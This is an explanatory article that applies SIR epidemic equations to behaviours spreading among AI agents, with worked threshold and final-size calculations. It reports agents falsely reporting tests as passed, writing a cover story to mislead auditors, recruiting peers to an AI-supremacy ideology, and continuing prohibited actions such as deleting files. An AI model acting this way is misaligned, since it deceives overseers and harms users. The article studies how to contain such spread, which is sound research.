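# Modelling the spread of persuasive or deceptive behaviour among AI systems with SIR equations

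## AI systems as a population, and behaviour as something that spreads

The SIR model is a set of equations that predicts how an infectious disease spreads through a population. It goes back to a 1927 paper by W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick. The model divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those who have it and can pass it on, and those who have had it and can no longer do either. The equations use the rates at which people move between these groups to predict whether an outbreak grows and how many people it infects. Since the 1950s, researchers have applied similar models to rumours, fads and scientific theories.

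AI systems are a newer candidate for disease equations, and many of them now exchange messages with one another. Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, connected tens of thousands of them at its peak, as Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues note in *Mind Viruses* (2026). If one system starts to campaign for a cause, or to hide what it is doing, others may pick up the behaviour from it. Whether disease equations fit that process depends first on what counts as one AI system, which is less obvious than what counts as one person.

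### What counts as one AI system

A language model consists of weights, numbers that are adjusted in training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. They hold the facts and dispositions the model learned in training. Everything else the model can use is in its context: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any documents it has looked up, and its own replies so far. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the context "working memory".

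Developers run many copies of the same model at once. Each copy has its own context, so two copies with identical weights can behave quite differently. A copy can't be identified by its hardware, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive turns of a single conversation, while one chip handles several conversations in parallel. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use these facts to argue about which part of a language model, if any, might be a mind. They distinguish the model itself from the "physical instance" (a piece of hardware running it) and the "virtual instance" (the model as it takes part in one conversation), and they favour the virtual instance. The virtual instance is also the natural meaning of "copy" when tracking a behaviour. This definition is awkward for services that switch a conversation from one model to another partway through,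 because the context then continues under different weights.

A session is one stretch of work that starts with a fresh context and ends when the system discards that context. An agent is a model run with a task and tools, so it can edit files, run programs and send messages as well as answer questions. An agent can outlast a session if it keeps notes.

Counting the agents is harder. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an invented case in which the Claude app offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from another company and send a cluster of small, cheap agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI visits the user about a defence contractor's network, and the small agents no longer exist. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, or as eighteen with separate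 tasks and memories. For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues look for entities with stable and coherent goals, because a penalty can deter only those.

An epidemic model needs a different unit, one that can have the behaviour while others do not. The size of the population therefore depends on where the behaviour is. The eighteen Claudes are eighteen members if the behaviour is in the context, but closer to one if it is in the weights, because no copy can have the disposition unless they all do.

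### Four places where a behaviour can sit

Suppose an agent that writes software learns from a colleague's message to report its tests as passed without running them. The habit then sits in its context and usually lasts no longer than the session. On Anthropic's hosted service, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever state the agent built up disappears at the end, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. The habit may disappear even sooner, because when a context fills up, the software replaces the conversation with a summary written by the model. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that this step can drop details.

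The agent may also save the habit in a memory file, which it reads again in later sessions. In the set-up that Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes, the software automatically adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. A note that tests "can be marked as passed" would therefore reach every later session at its first step. It can also reach other agents, because several sessions can read and write to the same store of files. Files are fairly easy to repair once somebody notices the problem, because the hosted service keeps earlier versions for at least thirty days and an operator can write the old text back.

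The third place the behaviour can be stored is the model's weights. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on new data, and the model then starts to reproduce the patterns in that data, as Anthropic explains in its glossary. If the data include enough false test reports, the next version of the model may produce them without a message or file prompting it, and every copy will have the same tendency. Clearing contexts and deleting files would not remove that tendency, so the developer would have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

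Finally, the behaviour can persist in a person. A programmer watches an assistant skip the tests, finds it convenient, and asks the next assistant, from a different company, to do the same. AI developers cannot reset that person's habit. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues fitted epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation that physicists took up after the Second World War, in *The power of a good idea*. They point out that people have no equivalent of an immune system to clear an idea away, and that a physicist who has dropped a technique can return to it whenever it becomes useful again.

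### Persuasion, deception and passing it on

A system behaves persuasively when it sends messages that tend to change what the recipient believes or does. It behaves deceptively when what it writes or does tends to give others a false belief, for instance about its own actions. Neither definition depends on whether the system has intentions, so an observer can apply both to a record of what it did.

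Papadopoulos and colleagues observed both persuasion and deception in teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. They gave one agent in each team a prompt designed to make it promote an ideology. In a fairly harmless case of persuasion, an agent promoting whale welfare asked its colleagues to "help me save the next voice - human and cetacean", and they began to write code for translating whale calls. In another run, the ideology was the supremacy of AI over humans. One agent's final memory file claimed that audit logs attributed a rise in traffic to "Routine System-Level Maintenance", when the traffic came from the agents' own campaign. This was a deceptive cover story whether or not the logs contained that explanation.

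In the second run the agents recruited one another openly. The cover story was for anyone who might read the logs, and an auditor who believed it would have been deceived without becoming a deceiver. The analogy with disease depends on the behaviour making each new host pass it on, as people with measles pass on the virus by breathing. Papadopoulos and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a "mind virus", an idea or goal that makes an infected agent change its behaviour in ways that infect others. Bettencourt and colleagues likewise count people as adopters only if they are able to spread the idea or are already spreading it.

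Deception meets the condition less easily than persuasion does. If a listener believes a lie but never repeats it, the lie spreads no further. If the listener repeats it in good faith, the false belief spreads, but there is still only one liar. Deceptive behaviour spreads only when recipients learn the practice, from an instruction or an example, and go on to teach it to others. Anyone who models "the spread of deception" has to say whether they are counting the false claim or the practice, because the two counts can differ greatly.

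The same experiments show that, even with persuasion, agents can adopt an idea without passing it on. In the coding teams, the researchers counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology, whether or not it had recruited anyone. The first agent did much of the recruiting directly, and when the researchers allowed it to contact only one colleague, the idea often spread no further. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context between sessions. An agent counted as infected only if its files also contained directives likely to make it spread the idea in its next session, a criterion much closer to what an epidemic model needs. Even then, the idea could change as it spread. One message began as a call to take a stance on AI rights, but after passing through several agents it had become advice to treat "the next mind" as real, so the chain of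 infection continued even though the original ideology had largely gone.

Under this condition, the three groups of the SIR model apply to AI systems. A susceptible system has not taken up the behaviour but could if exposed to it. A carrier has taken it up and can pass it on. A recovered system no longer shows the behaviour and will not take it up again. Modellers also count members that were immune from the start as recovered, which would include agents protected by a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost entirely immune. An agent that has only lost its context does not count as recovered, because it can take up the same behaviour again.

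### How epidemic models came to be used for ideas

Bettencourt and colleagues date the first epidemic-style models of social contagion to 1953. About a decade later, William Goffman, a mathematician working on information retrieval at Western Reserve University, and Vaun Newill, of its medical school, applied such models to scientific ideas. In their 1964 paper, which Harmon describes in *Remembering William Goffman* (2008), they divided a population into infectives, susceptibles and removals, treated a book or journal as the vector, and used the ideas of Newton, Darwin and Freud as examples of epidemics. They also allowed for people who transmit an idea without holding it, which Harmon calls the "Typhoid Mary" phenomenon. An equivalent in AI systems is a shared memory that stores incoming text word for word, which can pass on a malicious instruction even though no agent has been persuaded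 of anything.

The analogy with epidemics was meant to explain why a research field suddenly grows and to predict which field would grow next. In 1966, Goffman applied it to research on mast cells, a type of immune cell, using a bibliography that covered 1877 to 1963. He counted authors as infective once they published on the subject and as removed one year after their last paper. Output was sparse until the Second World War, then rose to what Goffman regarded as epidemic proportions, and he projected that it would keep rising.

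*Communication and Epidemic Processes* (Goffman and Newill, 1967) claims that epidemic theory applies wherever information passes through a population, whose members "could be micro-organisms or even machines". Goffman and Newill also had a practical aim. They saw a library search system as a way to start an epidemic on purpose, by bringing readers into contact with the authors they need.

The main warning about the analogy comes from *Epidemics and Rumours*, a short note that Daley and Kendall published in *Nature* later in 1964, after Goffman and Newill's paper had appeared there. They agreed that the mathematics of epidemics can be applied to rumours, but pointed out that a modeller can build a rumour model in several ways, depending on what makes the rumour grow and what makes it fade. Even the qualitative results may differ from what the likeness to disease suggests.

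For decades few people checked epidemic models of how ideas spread against data, and Bettencourt and colleagues considered this a serious gap. They went through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page to count the authors who used Feynman diagrams, because many authors cited the founding papers without using the method and others used it without citing them. The fitted values suggested deliberate organisation and a very long lifetime for the idea, neither of which is typical of a disease. People usually want to acquire a useful idea and will seek out those who have it, whereas in an epidemic they stay at home to avoid infection.

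### Three things to ask of such a model

Goffman wanted the same equations to both explain and predict. Evidence that justifies using them for one purpose may be far from enough to justify the other.

The least demanding use of an SIR model is to name the parts of a process. Someone investigating a group of misbehaving agents can ask how each was exposed, what made it adopt the behaviour, whether it passed the behaviour on, and why it stopped. These questions are useful even if no equation fits, and they require only that an observer can tell carriers from non-carriers.

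To find a threshold, the model has to predict whether a behaviour will die out or grow. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rough rule: if each meeting infects the other agent with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others. If p is one in five, that means more than five others. The rule assumes that p stays about the same from one agent to the next, which is why they followed their chains for up to ten steps instead of measuring a single conversation. Daley and Kendall's warning matters most when looking for a threshold, because some rumour models have no threshold.

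Forecasting how many systems a behaviour will reach, and when, is harder still. The forecaster needs contact rates, the length of time a carrier stays active and the number of susceptibles. Bettencourt and colleagues found the number of susceptibles hard to estimate even for physicists, whose names are in print. Counting everyone who had not yet adopted the diagrams could greatly overstate it, while counting only those who eventually did would understate it. With AI agents, the forecaster must first work out whether the eighteen Claudes are eighteen susceptibles or one.

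## The SIR equations, the epidemic threshold and the final size

An epidemic can end with many susceptible people left and the germ as strong as ever, because the sick begin to recover faster than they infect others. Kermack and McKendrick (1927) showed this in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, when physicians commonly thought that epidemics ended because either the susceptible people had run out or the germ had weakened. Their argument also applies to a behaviour that passes between agents.

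Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that people remember the 1927 paper only for the SIR model. The paper's main model was more general and let a patient's infectiousness change during the illness. The SIR model is the special case in which the rates stay constant, and most of its results take only a few lines of algebra.

### The equations

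Let S, I and R be the shares of the population that are susceptible, carriers and recovered, so that S + I + R = 1. Three equations give the rate at which each share changes:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI is the rate at which agents become carriers. Each carrier exposes other agents at a constant rate, and β is the number of exposures per day that would convert an agent if it were susceptible. Only a share S of these reach an agent that is still susceptible, so each carrier produces βS new carriers a day, and all the carriers together produce βSI. The assumption that new cases are proportional to susceptibles times carriers is called mass action. The term appears with a minus sign in the first equation because every new carrier leaves the susceptible group.

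β combines two things that an investigator would measure separately: the contact rate c, which is how many agents a carrier exposes per day, and the adoption probability q, which is the chance that one exposure turns a susceptible agent into a carrier. So β = c × q. Halving the number of messages has the same effect in the equations as making each message half as convincing.

The term γI is the rate at which carriers move into the recovered group. A constant γ means a carrier's chance of recovering tomorrow does not depend on how long it has been a carrier. The time spent as a carrier then follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/γ (Hethcote, 2000, *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*).

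Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that write software, and one of them starts reporting tests as passed without running them and recommending that other agents do the same. Each agent with this habit (a carrier) exposes two others a day, and one exposure in five leads to adoption, so β = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 a day. Operators notice carriers at a rate of γ = 0.2 a day and add a warning to their instructions that stops the habit for good, so an agent remains a carrier for five days on average. About 37% of carriers keep the habit for more than five days and 14% for more than ten. The rates are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

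Some models define β differently. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) uses an SIR model to spread an extremist narrative through a network of language-model agents, with default values of β = 0.45 and γ = 0.1 per step. In this model, β is the chance that a carrier infects each susceptible neighbour in one step, so a carrier with ten susceptible neighbours would infect 4.5 of them on average in its first step. Dividing 0.45 by 0.1 therefore does not give the total number of new carriers that one carrier produces. Both values are inputs to the simulation, so they are not evidence of how fast such a narrative really spreads.

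Equations written in shares of the population don't show how the contact rate c depends on population size. If the operator doubles the number of agents, c might stay the same or might double too. Kermack and McKendrick in effect assumed that c rises in proportion to population size, which is why they stated their threshold as a population density. Human data fit a constant c better. Hethcote cites figures for five diseases in communities of 1,000 to 400,000 people, in which the contact rate hardly rose with population size. The same would be true of agents in fixed teams of six, but if all the agents read one another's posts, doubling their number could double R0.

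### The threshold

The second equation can also be written as dI/dt = (βS − γ)I. The number of carriers grows when βS is larger than γ and shrinks when it is smaller. At the start nearly every agent is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the condition for growth is β > γ, or

R0 = β/γ > 1.

R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of new carriers that one carrier produces when everyone else is susceptible. It equals β conversions a day multiplied by the 1/γ days that an agent remains a carrier. In the example, a carrier exposes ten agents over five days and converts one in five of them, so R0 = 2. The 1/p rule from Papadopoulos and colleagues is equivalent to the condition R0 > 1. Here it requires more than five meetings per carrier for the behaviour to spread, and each carrier has ten.

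Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, traces the concept of a threshold quantity to Ronald Ross, who calculated that malaria would die out if the number of mosquitoes fell below a critical level. Neither Ross nor Kermack and McKendrick gave the quantity a name.

R0 determines whether the behaviour spreads, but not how fast. While S is close to 1, the number of carriers grows at a rate of β − γ, here 0.2 a day, and doubles every 3.5 days (ln 2 divided by 0.2). Starting from one carrier, the equations give about 50 carriers on day 20 and about 350 on day 30. If both rates were a tenth as large, R0 would still be 2, but doubling would take 35 days.

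Estimating R0 from an early growth curve also requires knowing how long carriers keep the behaviour. In the SIR model, R0 = 1 + r/γ, where r is the growth rate and γ is the recovery rate. Growth of 20% a day implies an R0 of 2 if carriers keep the behaviour for an average of five days, but 3 if they keep it for ten. An operator who sees the number of false test reports doubling twice a week therefore needs to find out how long each agent keeps making them to estimate R0.

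### The peak

As the behaviour spreads, more of a carrier's messages reach agents that already have it or have recovered from it. The average number of new carriers per carrier therefore falls from R0 to R0 × S, where S is the fraction of agents still susceptible. It reaches 1 when S = 1/R0, after which the number of carriers declines. With R0 = 2, this happens when half the agents are still susceptible.

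To find the height of the peak, divide the second equation by the first. Time drops out:

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0 S)

Integrating from the start, where S is nearly 1 and I is nearly 0, gives

I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R0.

Putting in S = 1/R0 gives the largest share that are carriers at the same time:

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

For R0 = 2, the number of current carriers peaks at 1,534 agents, or 15.3%, on about day 45 if the spread starts from a single carrier. By then, 5,000 agents have taken up the habit and about 3,470 of them have recovered. An operator who counts only current carriers would miss more than two-thirds of the agents affected so far.

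### The final size

The spread continues after the peak because more than 1,500 carriers are still active and producing new ones, though fewer than one each on average. The number of carriers also falls more slowly than it rose, eventually halving every 5.8 days.

Let z be the final size, the share of agents that have ever been carriers when the spread is over. At that point I = 0 and S = 1 − z. Putting these into the equation for I gives ln(1 − z) = −R0 z, or

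z = 1 − exp(−R0 z).

No simple formula gives z, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. With R0 = 2 and a starting guess of z = 1, the right-hand side is 0.865. Substituting that value gives 0.823, then 0.807, then 0.801, and the sequence settles at 0.797. So 7,968 of the 10,000 agents take up the behaviour, about 3,000 of them after the peak, and 2,032 never do.

Diekmann and colleagues also explain the relation using probability, without calculus. If 7,968 of 10,000 agents become carriers and each makes two exposures strong enough to convert a susceptible agent, there are about 15,900 such exposures, an average of 1.59 per agent. When these are spread at random, some agents get three or four and others get none. The share that gets none, and so escapes, is exp(−1.59), or 20.3%. Apart from zero, the final size is the only number of carriers for which the carriers and the agents that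 escape add up to the whole population.

The final size rises steeply just above the threshold and then levels off:

| R0 | Peak share of carriers | Final size | Immune share that prevents take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| 1.2 | 1.5% | 31.4% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 79.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 94.0% | 66.7% |

Kermack and McKendrick had a rule of thumb for the top of this table. If a population is slightly above its threshold size, the epidemic infects about twice the excess. When R0 = 1.1, the threshold is 9,091 agents, so a population of 10,000 exceeds it by 909. Twice that is 1,818, close to the exact answer of 1,761. The rule fails for larger values of R0. At R0 = 2, it gives 10,000, which would mean that every agent takes up the habit. Kermack and McKendrick used the steep rise in epidemic size near the threshold to explain why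 large epidemics sometimes break out with very little apparent cause.

The final size depends on R0 alone, both in the SIR model and well beyond it. In the general 1927 model, a carrier might recruit heavily on its first day and hardly at all later, or recruit no one for the first week. Diekmann and colleagues show that the final-size relation is unchanged as long as the average total recruited per carrier is the same. The height and timing of the peak do depend on when carriers recruit. An investigator who can estimate R0 but knows little about that timing can therefore say more about the final size than about the peak.

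The final-size relation assumes that a late exposure is as likely to convert a susceptible agent as an early one. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* gives the example of people who violate this assumption by changing their social habits once a disease becomes common. If the company warned all its agents on day 40, the formula would overstate the total number converted.

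Epidemiologists also use the final-size relation in reverse, to estimate R0 after an outbreak. Blood samples from Yale freshmen showed that 25% were susceptible to rubella at the start of the year and 9% at the end. Hethcote calculates an R0 of about 6.4 from these two figures. This method is attractive for AI agents because a log of which agents ever misreported a test is easier to obtain than a record of who persuaded whom.

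### How many immune agents prevent take-off

Suppose the operator protects a share v of the agents before the behaviour appears, for instance with a warning in their instructions. A carrier then converts only R0(1 − v) others on average, and the behaviour cannot take off if this number is 1 or less. The critical immune share is therefore

v = 1 − 1/R0.

In the example, the critical share is 50%, or 5,000 agents. The other 5,000 get no warning, but they are safe from a large outbreak because so many of a carrier's messages go to warned agents, which ignore them. Hethcote gives critical shares of 94% for measles, with an R0 of about 16, and 80% for smallpox, with an R0 of about 5. This difference is consistent with vaccination having eradicated smallpox but not measles.

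Protecting fewer agents still helps. If 3,000 agents have the warning, the reproduction number falls to 1.4, and the behaviour reaches about 3,580 of the other 7,000. Without any warnings, it would have reached about 5,580 of those 7,000, so warning 3,000 agents also protects about 2,000 unwarned ones.

A warning that doesn't work on every agent has to go to more of them. If it works on nine agents in ten, the operator must warn 56% of all agents to make 50% immune. The measles vaccine protects about 95% of the people who receive it, and Hethcote calculates that a single-dose programme would have to vaccinate 99% of the population. The calculation for agents also assumes that immune agents don't pass the behaviour on.

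One carrier fails to set off a spread if 50% of agents are immune from the start. When immunity comes from the spread itself, the number of carriers starts to fall once half the agents have taken up the behaviour, but 1,534 agents are active by then, and the share that has taken it up climbs to nearly 80%.

### Why a behaviour can die out above the threshold

With R0 = 2, the equations always produce a large outbreak, even from a single carrier, because they treat the number of carriers as a continuous quantity that can grow from 1 to 1.2. A real carrier converts a whole number of agents, and it may recover before it converts any. The simple model leaves out this possibility, which Brauer regards as a serious shortcoming at the start of an outbreak, when there are few carriers and chance matters most.

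The chance of dying out follows from asking what happens first, an argument that *Emergence failure of early epidemics* sets out for a more complicated model. A lone carrier converts others at rate β = 0.4 and recovers at rate γ = 0.2. The first event is therefore a conversion with probability 2/3 and a recovery with probability 1/3. Let x be the probability that the spread from one carrier eventually dies out. If the carrier recovers first, the spread is over. If it converts another agent first, there are two carriers, and both of their chains must die out, which has probability x². So

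x = 1/3 + (2/3)x².

The solutions are x = 1 and x = 1/2. When R0 is above 1, the smaller solution is the correct one, and for general rates it equals 1/R0. In the example, a single carrier therefore fails to start an epidemic half the time, even though the behaviour is well above the threshold. These failed outbreaks involve two agents on average, including the first carrier.

An outbreak that starts with several carriers dies out early only if every carrier's chain of transmission fails. If each chain fails with probability 1/2, five chains all fail with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. This assumes the chains fail independently, which might not hold for five agents that picked up the behaviour from the same badly worded prompt.

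The average outcome can mislead because chance affects whether a behaviour takes off. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) approximates the expected number of cases as the probability of take-off, times the population, times the final size. For the example, this is 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.797, or about 3,980 agents. Almost no run would end near that number, because about half would end with a handful of carriers and the other half with close to 8,000. One small test in which a behaviour dies out is therefore weak evidence that R0 is below 1.

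The 1/R0 probability of dying out assumes exponentially distributed infectious periods. Some carriers recover almost at once and others stay infectious for weeks, so a third convert nobody. If every carrier stayed infectious for exactly five days, R0 would still be 2 and the final size would still be 79.7%, but the probability of dying out would fall from 50% to 20%. Greater differences between carriers raise this probability. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading and many infected no one. For a given R0, this pattern makes failed introductions more common, but those that succeed can grow very suddenly.

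### When agents differ: the next-generation matrix

So far, all 10,000 agents have been alike. Suppose instead that 1,000 of them are coordinators, which assign tasks and send many messages, and 9,000 are workers, which mostly report back. A single count of new carriers per carrier no longer describes the spread, because the count depends on which type the carrier is and which type it converts. The next-generation matrix records each combination:

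| | From one coordinator | From one worker |
|---|---|---|
| New coordinators | 1 | 0.5 |
| New workers | 2 | 1 |

A coordinator produces three new carriers in total and a worker produces one and a half. We can follow the spread by applying the table one generation at a time. One coordinator produces one coordinator and two workers. Those three carriers produce two coordinators and four workers, which in turn produce four coordinators and eight workers. From the second generation on, there are two workers for each coordinator, and the total doubles each time.

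R0 is this factor of 2, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. It is the number by which the matrix multiplies a mix of carriers whose proportions stay the same, and Brauer describes that mix as defining a "typical" carrier. Averaging over the whole population, with one coordinator for every nine workers, would give 1.65. This is too low because coordinators receive more exposures as well as sending more, so they are a tenth of the agents but a third of the carriers.

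The matrix also shows where protection does the most good. If the operator makes all 1,000 coordinators immune, only the entry for workers converting workers remains. That entry is 1, so the behaviour is at its threshold and cannot take off. Protecting agents at random would take 5,000 warnings to achieve the same effect. Similarly, Brauer reports that control measures aimed at a small, very active group have been very effective against sexually transmitted diseases.

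Kermack and McKendrick worked out a two-type case for diseases such as malaria, which pass back and forth between people and an insect. The threshold applies to the product of the two population densities rather than to either density alone, so a shortage of either population can prevent an epidemic. The matrix gives the same result. If one carrier of type A produces four of type B, and one of type B produces half a carrier of type A on average, then one A leads to two A's after two generations. R0 is the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is above 1 even though each carrier of type B produces fewer than one new carrier.

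### What the derivation assumed

Kermack and McKendrick compared their constant-rate formula with weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906, and the curve roughly matched the figures. They listed their assumptions about the rats that carried the plague: all were equally susceptible and equally exposed, rates stayed constant during the illness, every case ended in death or immunity, and fleas were so plentiful that the rats in effect infected one another directly. They wrote that none of these assumptions was strictly true and advised against deducing the real rates from the fit.

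For agents, the results above rest on six assumptions.

- Mixing is random. Every agent is equally likely to meet every other, which is what justifies multiplying S by I. Hethcote calls this unrealistic even for people, since children have more contacts than adults. An agent that only ever messages five teammates soon runs out of new ones to convert, however many susceptible agents there are elsewhere.

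- Exposures act independently. Each has the same chance of converting an agent, whatever came before. At 20% per exposure, five exposures convert 67% of agents. If agents resisted one colleague but gave in to two, a lone carrier would convert nobody, and R0 would not indicate whether the behaviour could spread from a larger group.

- One adoption probability applies to all agents at all times. The next-generation matrix relaxes this by allowing several types, but each type still has fixed values. An agent that is sceptical in the morning and, after a change of instructions, credulous in the afternoon does not fit.

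- Recovery is permanent. If recovered agents can take up the behaviour again, the appropriate equations are the SIS or SIRS models, and a behaviour with R0 above 1 can persist indefinitely instead of burning out.

- The population is closed: no agents join or leave. Diallo, Ezzinbi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, defend this for waves of COVID-19 because they last weeks to months, too short for births and other deaths to matter much. The defence is weaker for agents. The example takes 45 days to reach its peak, and in that time an operator could replace every one of the 10,000 agents several times over.

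- Nobody starts the behaviour without exposure to a carrier. Every new case in the equations comes from βSI, so a population with no carriers stays that way. An agent might, however, begin to misreport tests simply because that is easier than running them. Such spontaneous onset would add a flow of new carriers that does not depend on I, and the behaviour would keep reappearing even below the threshold. With R0 = 0.5, each spontaneous case would lead to two carriers on average, counting itself, before its chain died out.

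## How one AI system takes up a behaviour from another

In the worked example, one exposure in five turns a susceptible agent into a carrier. This assumed figure combines several events. Suppose one agent tells another that it can report tests as passed without running them. The second agent has to read the message (exposure) and go along with it (acceptance). It then has to keep the habit after its session ends, usually by writing it into a file (storage), and recommend it to somebody else (passing on). If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time.

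In the equations, the adoption probability q covers acceptance and storage, and the contact rate c covers exposure and passing on. Passing on is part of c because a carrier that never mentions the behaviour doesn't expose other systems to it, however many it works with. R0 depends on both q and c, so an experiment that measures only how often agents accept a suggestion can't show whether the suggestion would spread.

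### Which agents accept

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed behaviours through all four steps. In their coding teams, the agent that started the spread could only message the others. After each agent had taken 30 turns, the software sent a notice that it was about to wipe the agents' contexts and gave them a last chance to write in the memory files. The researchers used these files to judge adoption.

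Adoption depended heavily on which model an agent ran. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Harmless ideologies spread more widely, among agents running nearly every model. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not write about AI welfare in their memory files. The researchers attributed this mainly to a lack of skill, which would mean the agents failed to store the ideology rather than rejected it.

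In the second set-up, where agents met in pairs, the researchers also tried to spread four concrete actions, ranging from leaving a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. Even the first agent, which had the message in its own core instructions, deleted it and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly as well. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to recruit as the lighter Haiku 4.5, although both had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding teams. So an agent can be immune to one behaviour and susceptible to another, and a more capable model isn't reliably safer.

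These results are for unusually contagious messages. An automated search rewrote candidates over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best. The search failed for some aims, such as getting Haiku 4.5 agents to leak secrets and pass the instruction on.

Agents with blank core instructions were the easiest to recruit. Agents with a coding task were harder, mostly because carriers that had project files were occupied with them and didn't bring up the message. A test that looked only at recipients' responses would miss this failure to pass the message on. Telling agents that they were meeting through a social network made them more suspicious and cut adoption substantially.

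The warning, a single paragraph about ideas that come with a request to pass them on, had the largest effect and stopped all four actions from spreading. The researchers then searched for messages that would spread among warned Haiku 4.5 agents, but after 15 rounds and more than 150 messages, none had travelled beyond the first recipient. A few warned agents carried out the action but refused to pass it on.

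The short warning may have worked so well because it describes an open request to be repeated, which every message that spread over several hops had to contain. The researchers accept that a subtler message might get past the warning.

### Taking over unsafe work

An agent that would refuse a harmful request may still finish harmful work that another agent has begun. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese company Tencent in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as handling refunds or recovering a cloud service, each with a prohibited action and a safe way to resolve the problem. Each agent faced every scenario in three forms: a legitimate task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and an instruction to continue from a history in which an agent had already worked towards that action. A log outside the agent's control recorded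 whether it took the prohibited action.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe history to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so a single run accounts for five percentage points. Qwen's five-point rise means little, since two scenarios got worse and one got better. DeepSeek's rise is hard to dismiss, because nine scenarios changed, all for the worse. A model's record on direct requests is therefore not enough to predict what it will do with another system's half-finished work, and its record on ordinary tasks is even less useful for this.

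The exposure was artificial, because a Qwen model with weakened safeguards wrote the histories and the software presented them to each agent as the work done immediately before its turn. A message from another agent might carry less weight. The absence of harm is also hard to interpret. When the researchers cut the histories short, DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm in 60 runs, but these runs shouldn't be counted as resistance because none completed the task safely. Of the 60, 22 timed out and 38 ended unresolved.

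Wu and colleagues place these results within an epidemic model of agent sessions. A session is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. An exposed session has received unsafe material but has not yet acted on it or repeated it, a stage that the SIR model leaves out. The recovered group includes sessions that operators have isolated or reset, and a reset session can become susceptible again. When all agents are alike, the model gives

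R0 = dq,

where d is the average number of times a carrier hands its work to another session before it recovers, and q is the chance that the recipient adopts the behaviour. This is the R0 of the previous section, with d standing for c/γ.

Wu and colleagues advise against using the last column of the table as q. Doing so would imply that a behaviour spreads among Qwen agents if each carrier hands over its work slightly more than once, and among GLM-5.3 Flash agents if it does so more than 2.5 times. The researchers' benchmark measures whether the recipient commits the harm, but not whether the recipient would draw in anyone else or how often agents begin such behaviour on their own.

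### Storage, and a rough value for R0

How well a behaviour survives the end of a session depends on where the agent writes it down. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, each agent had a core instruction file that it could edit, and the software inserted this file into the agent's system prompt whenever it woke up. Each agent also had ordinary files, which it had to open itself. Of the agents that became carriers of the four actions, 88% put the message in the core instruction file and 12% elsewhere.

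| Where the carrier kept the message | Recruited the next agent | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core instruction file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Carriers that used other files failed mainly because they never tried to pass the message on. It was on disk, but they overlooked it or dismissed it at the start of the next session. With the rows weighted by 88 and 12, 28% of all meetings failed because of the carrier and 21% because the recipient resisted, which is what most safety tests look for.

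The same weights give an average success rate per meeting:

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50.

With a success rate of about 0.5, R0 ≈ 0.5n, where n is the number of new agents a carrier meets before it stops being a carrier. The number of carriers can grow if n is greater than two. In the worked example, each carrier exposes ten agents, so raising the success rate from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase R0 from 2 to 5 and the final size from 80% of the agents to 99%. If 60% of the 10,000 agents were immune because they ran on a model that resists as Sonnet 4.6 did, R0 would fall to about 2.

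This estimate has several limitations. The experiment did not measure n, and the 0.5 comes from messages selected for spreading, in agents that mostly woke up with nothing else to do, had ten turns to talk to a single partner and could rewrite their own core instructions. Averaging over the two kinds of carrier is exact only if both produce new carriers in the same 88 to 12 proportion. If carriers that use other files tend to produce more of their own kind, the calculation requires a next-generation matrix. A carrier that stays silent in one meeting may also stay silent in all of them, which would leave R0 unchanged but make early extinction more likely.

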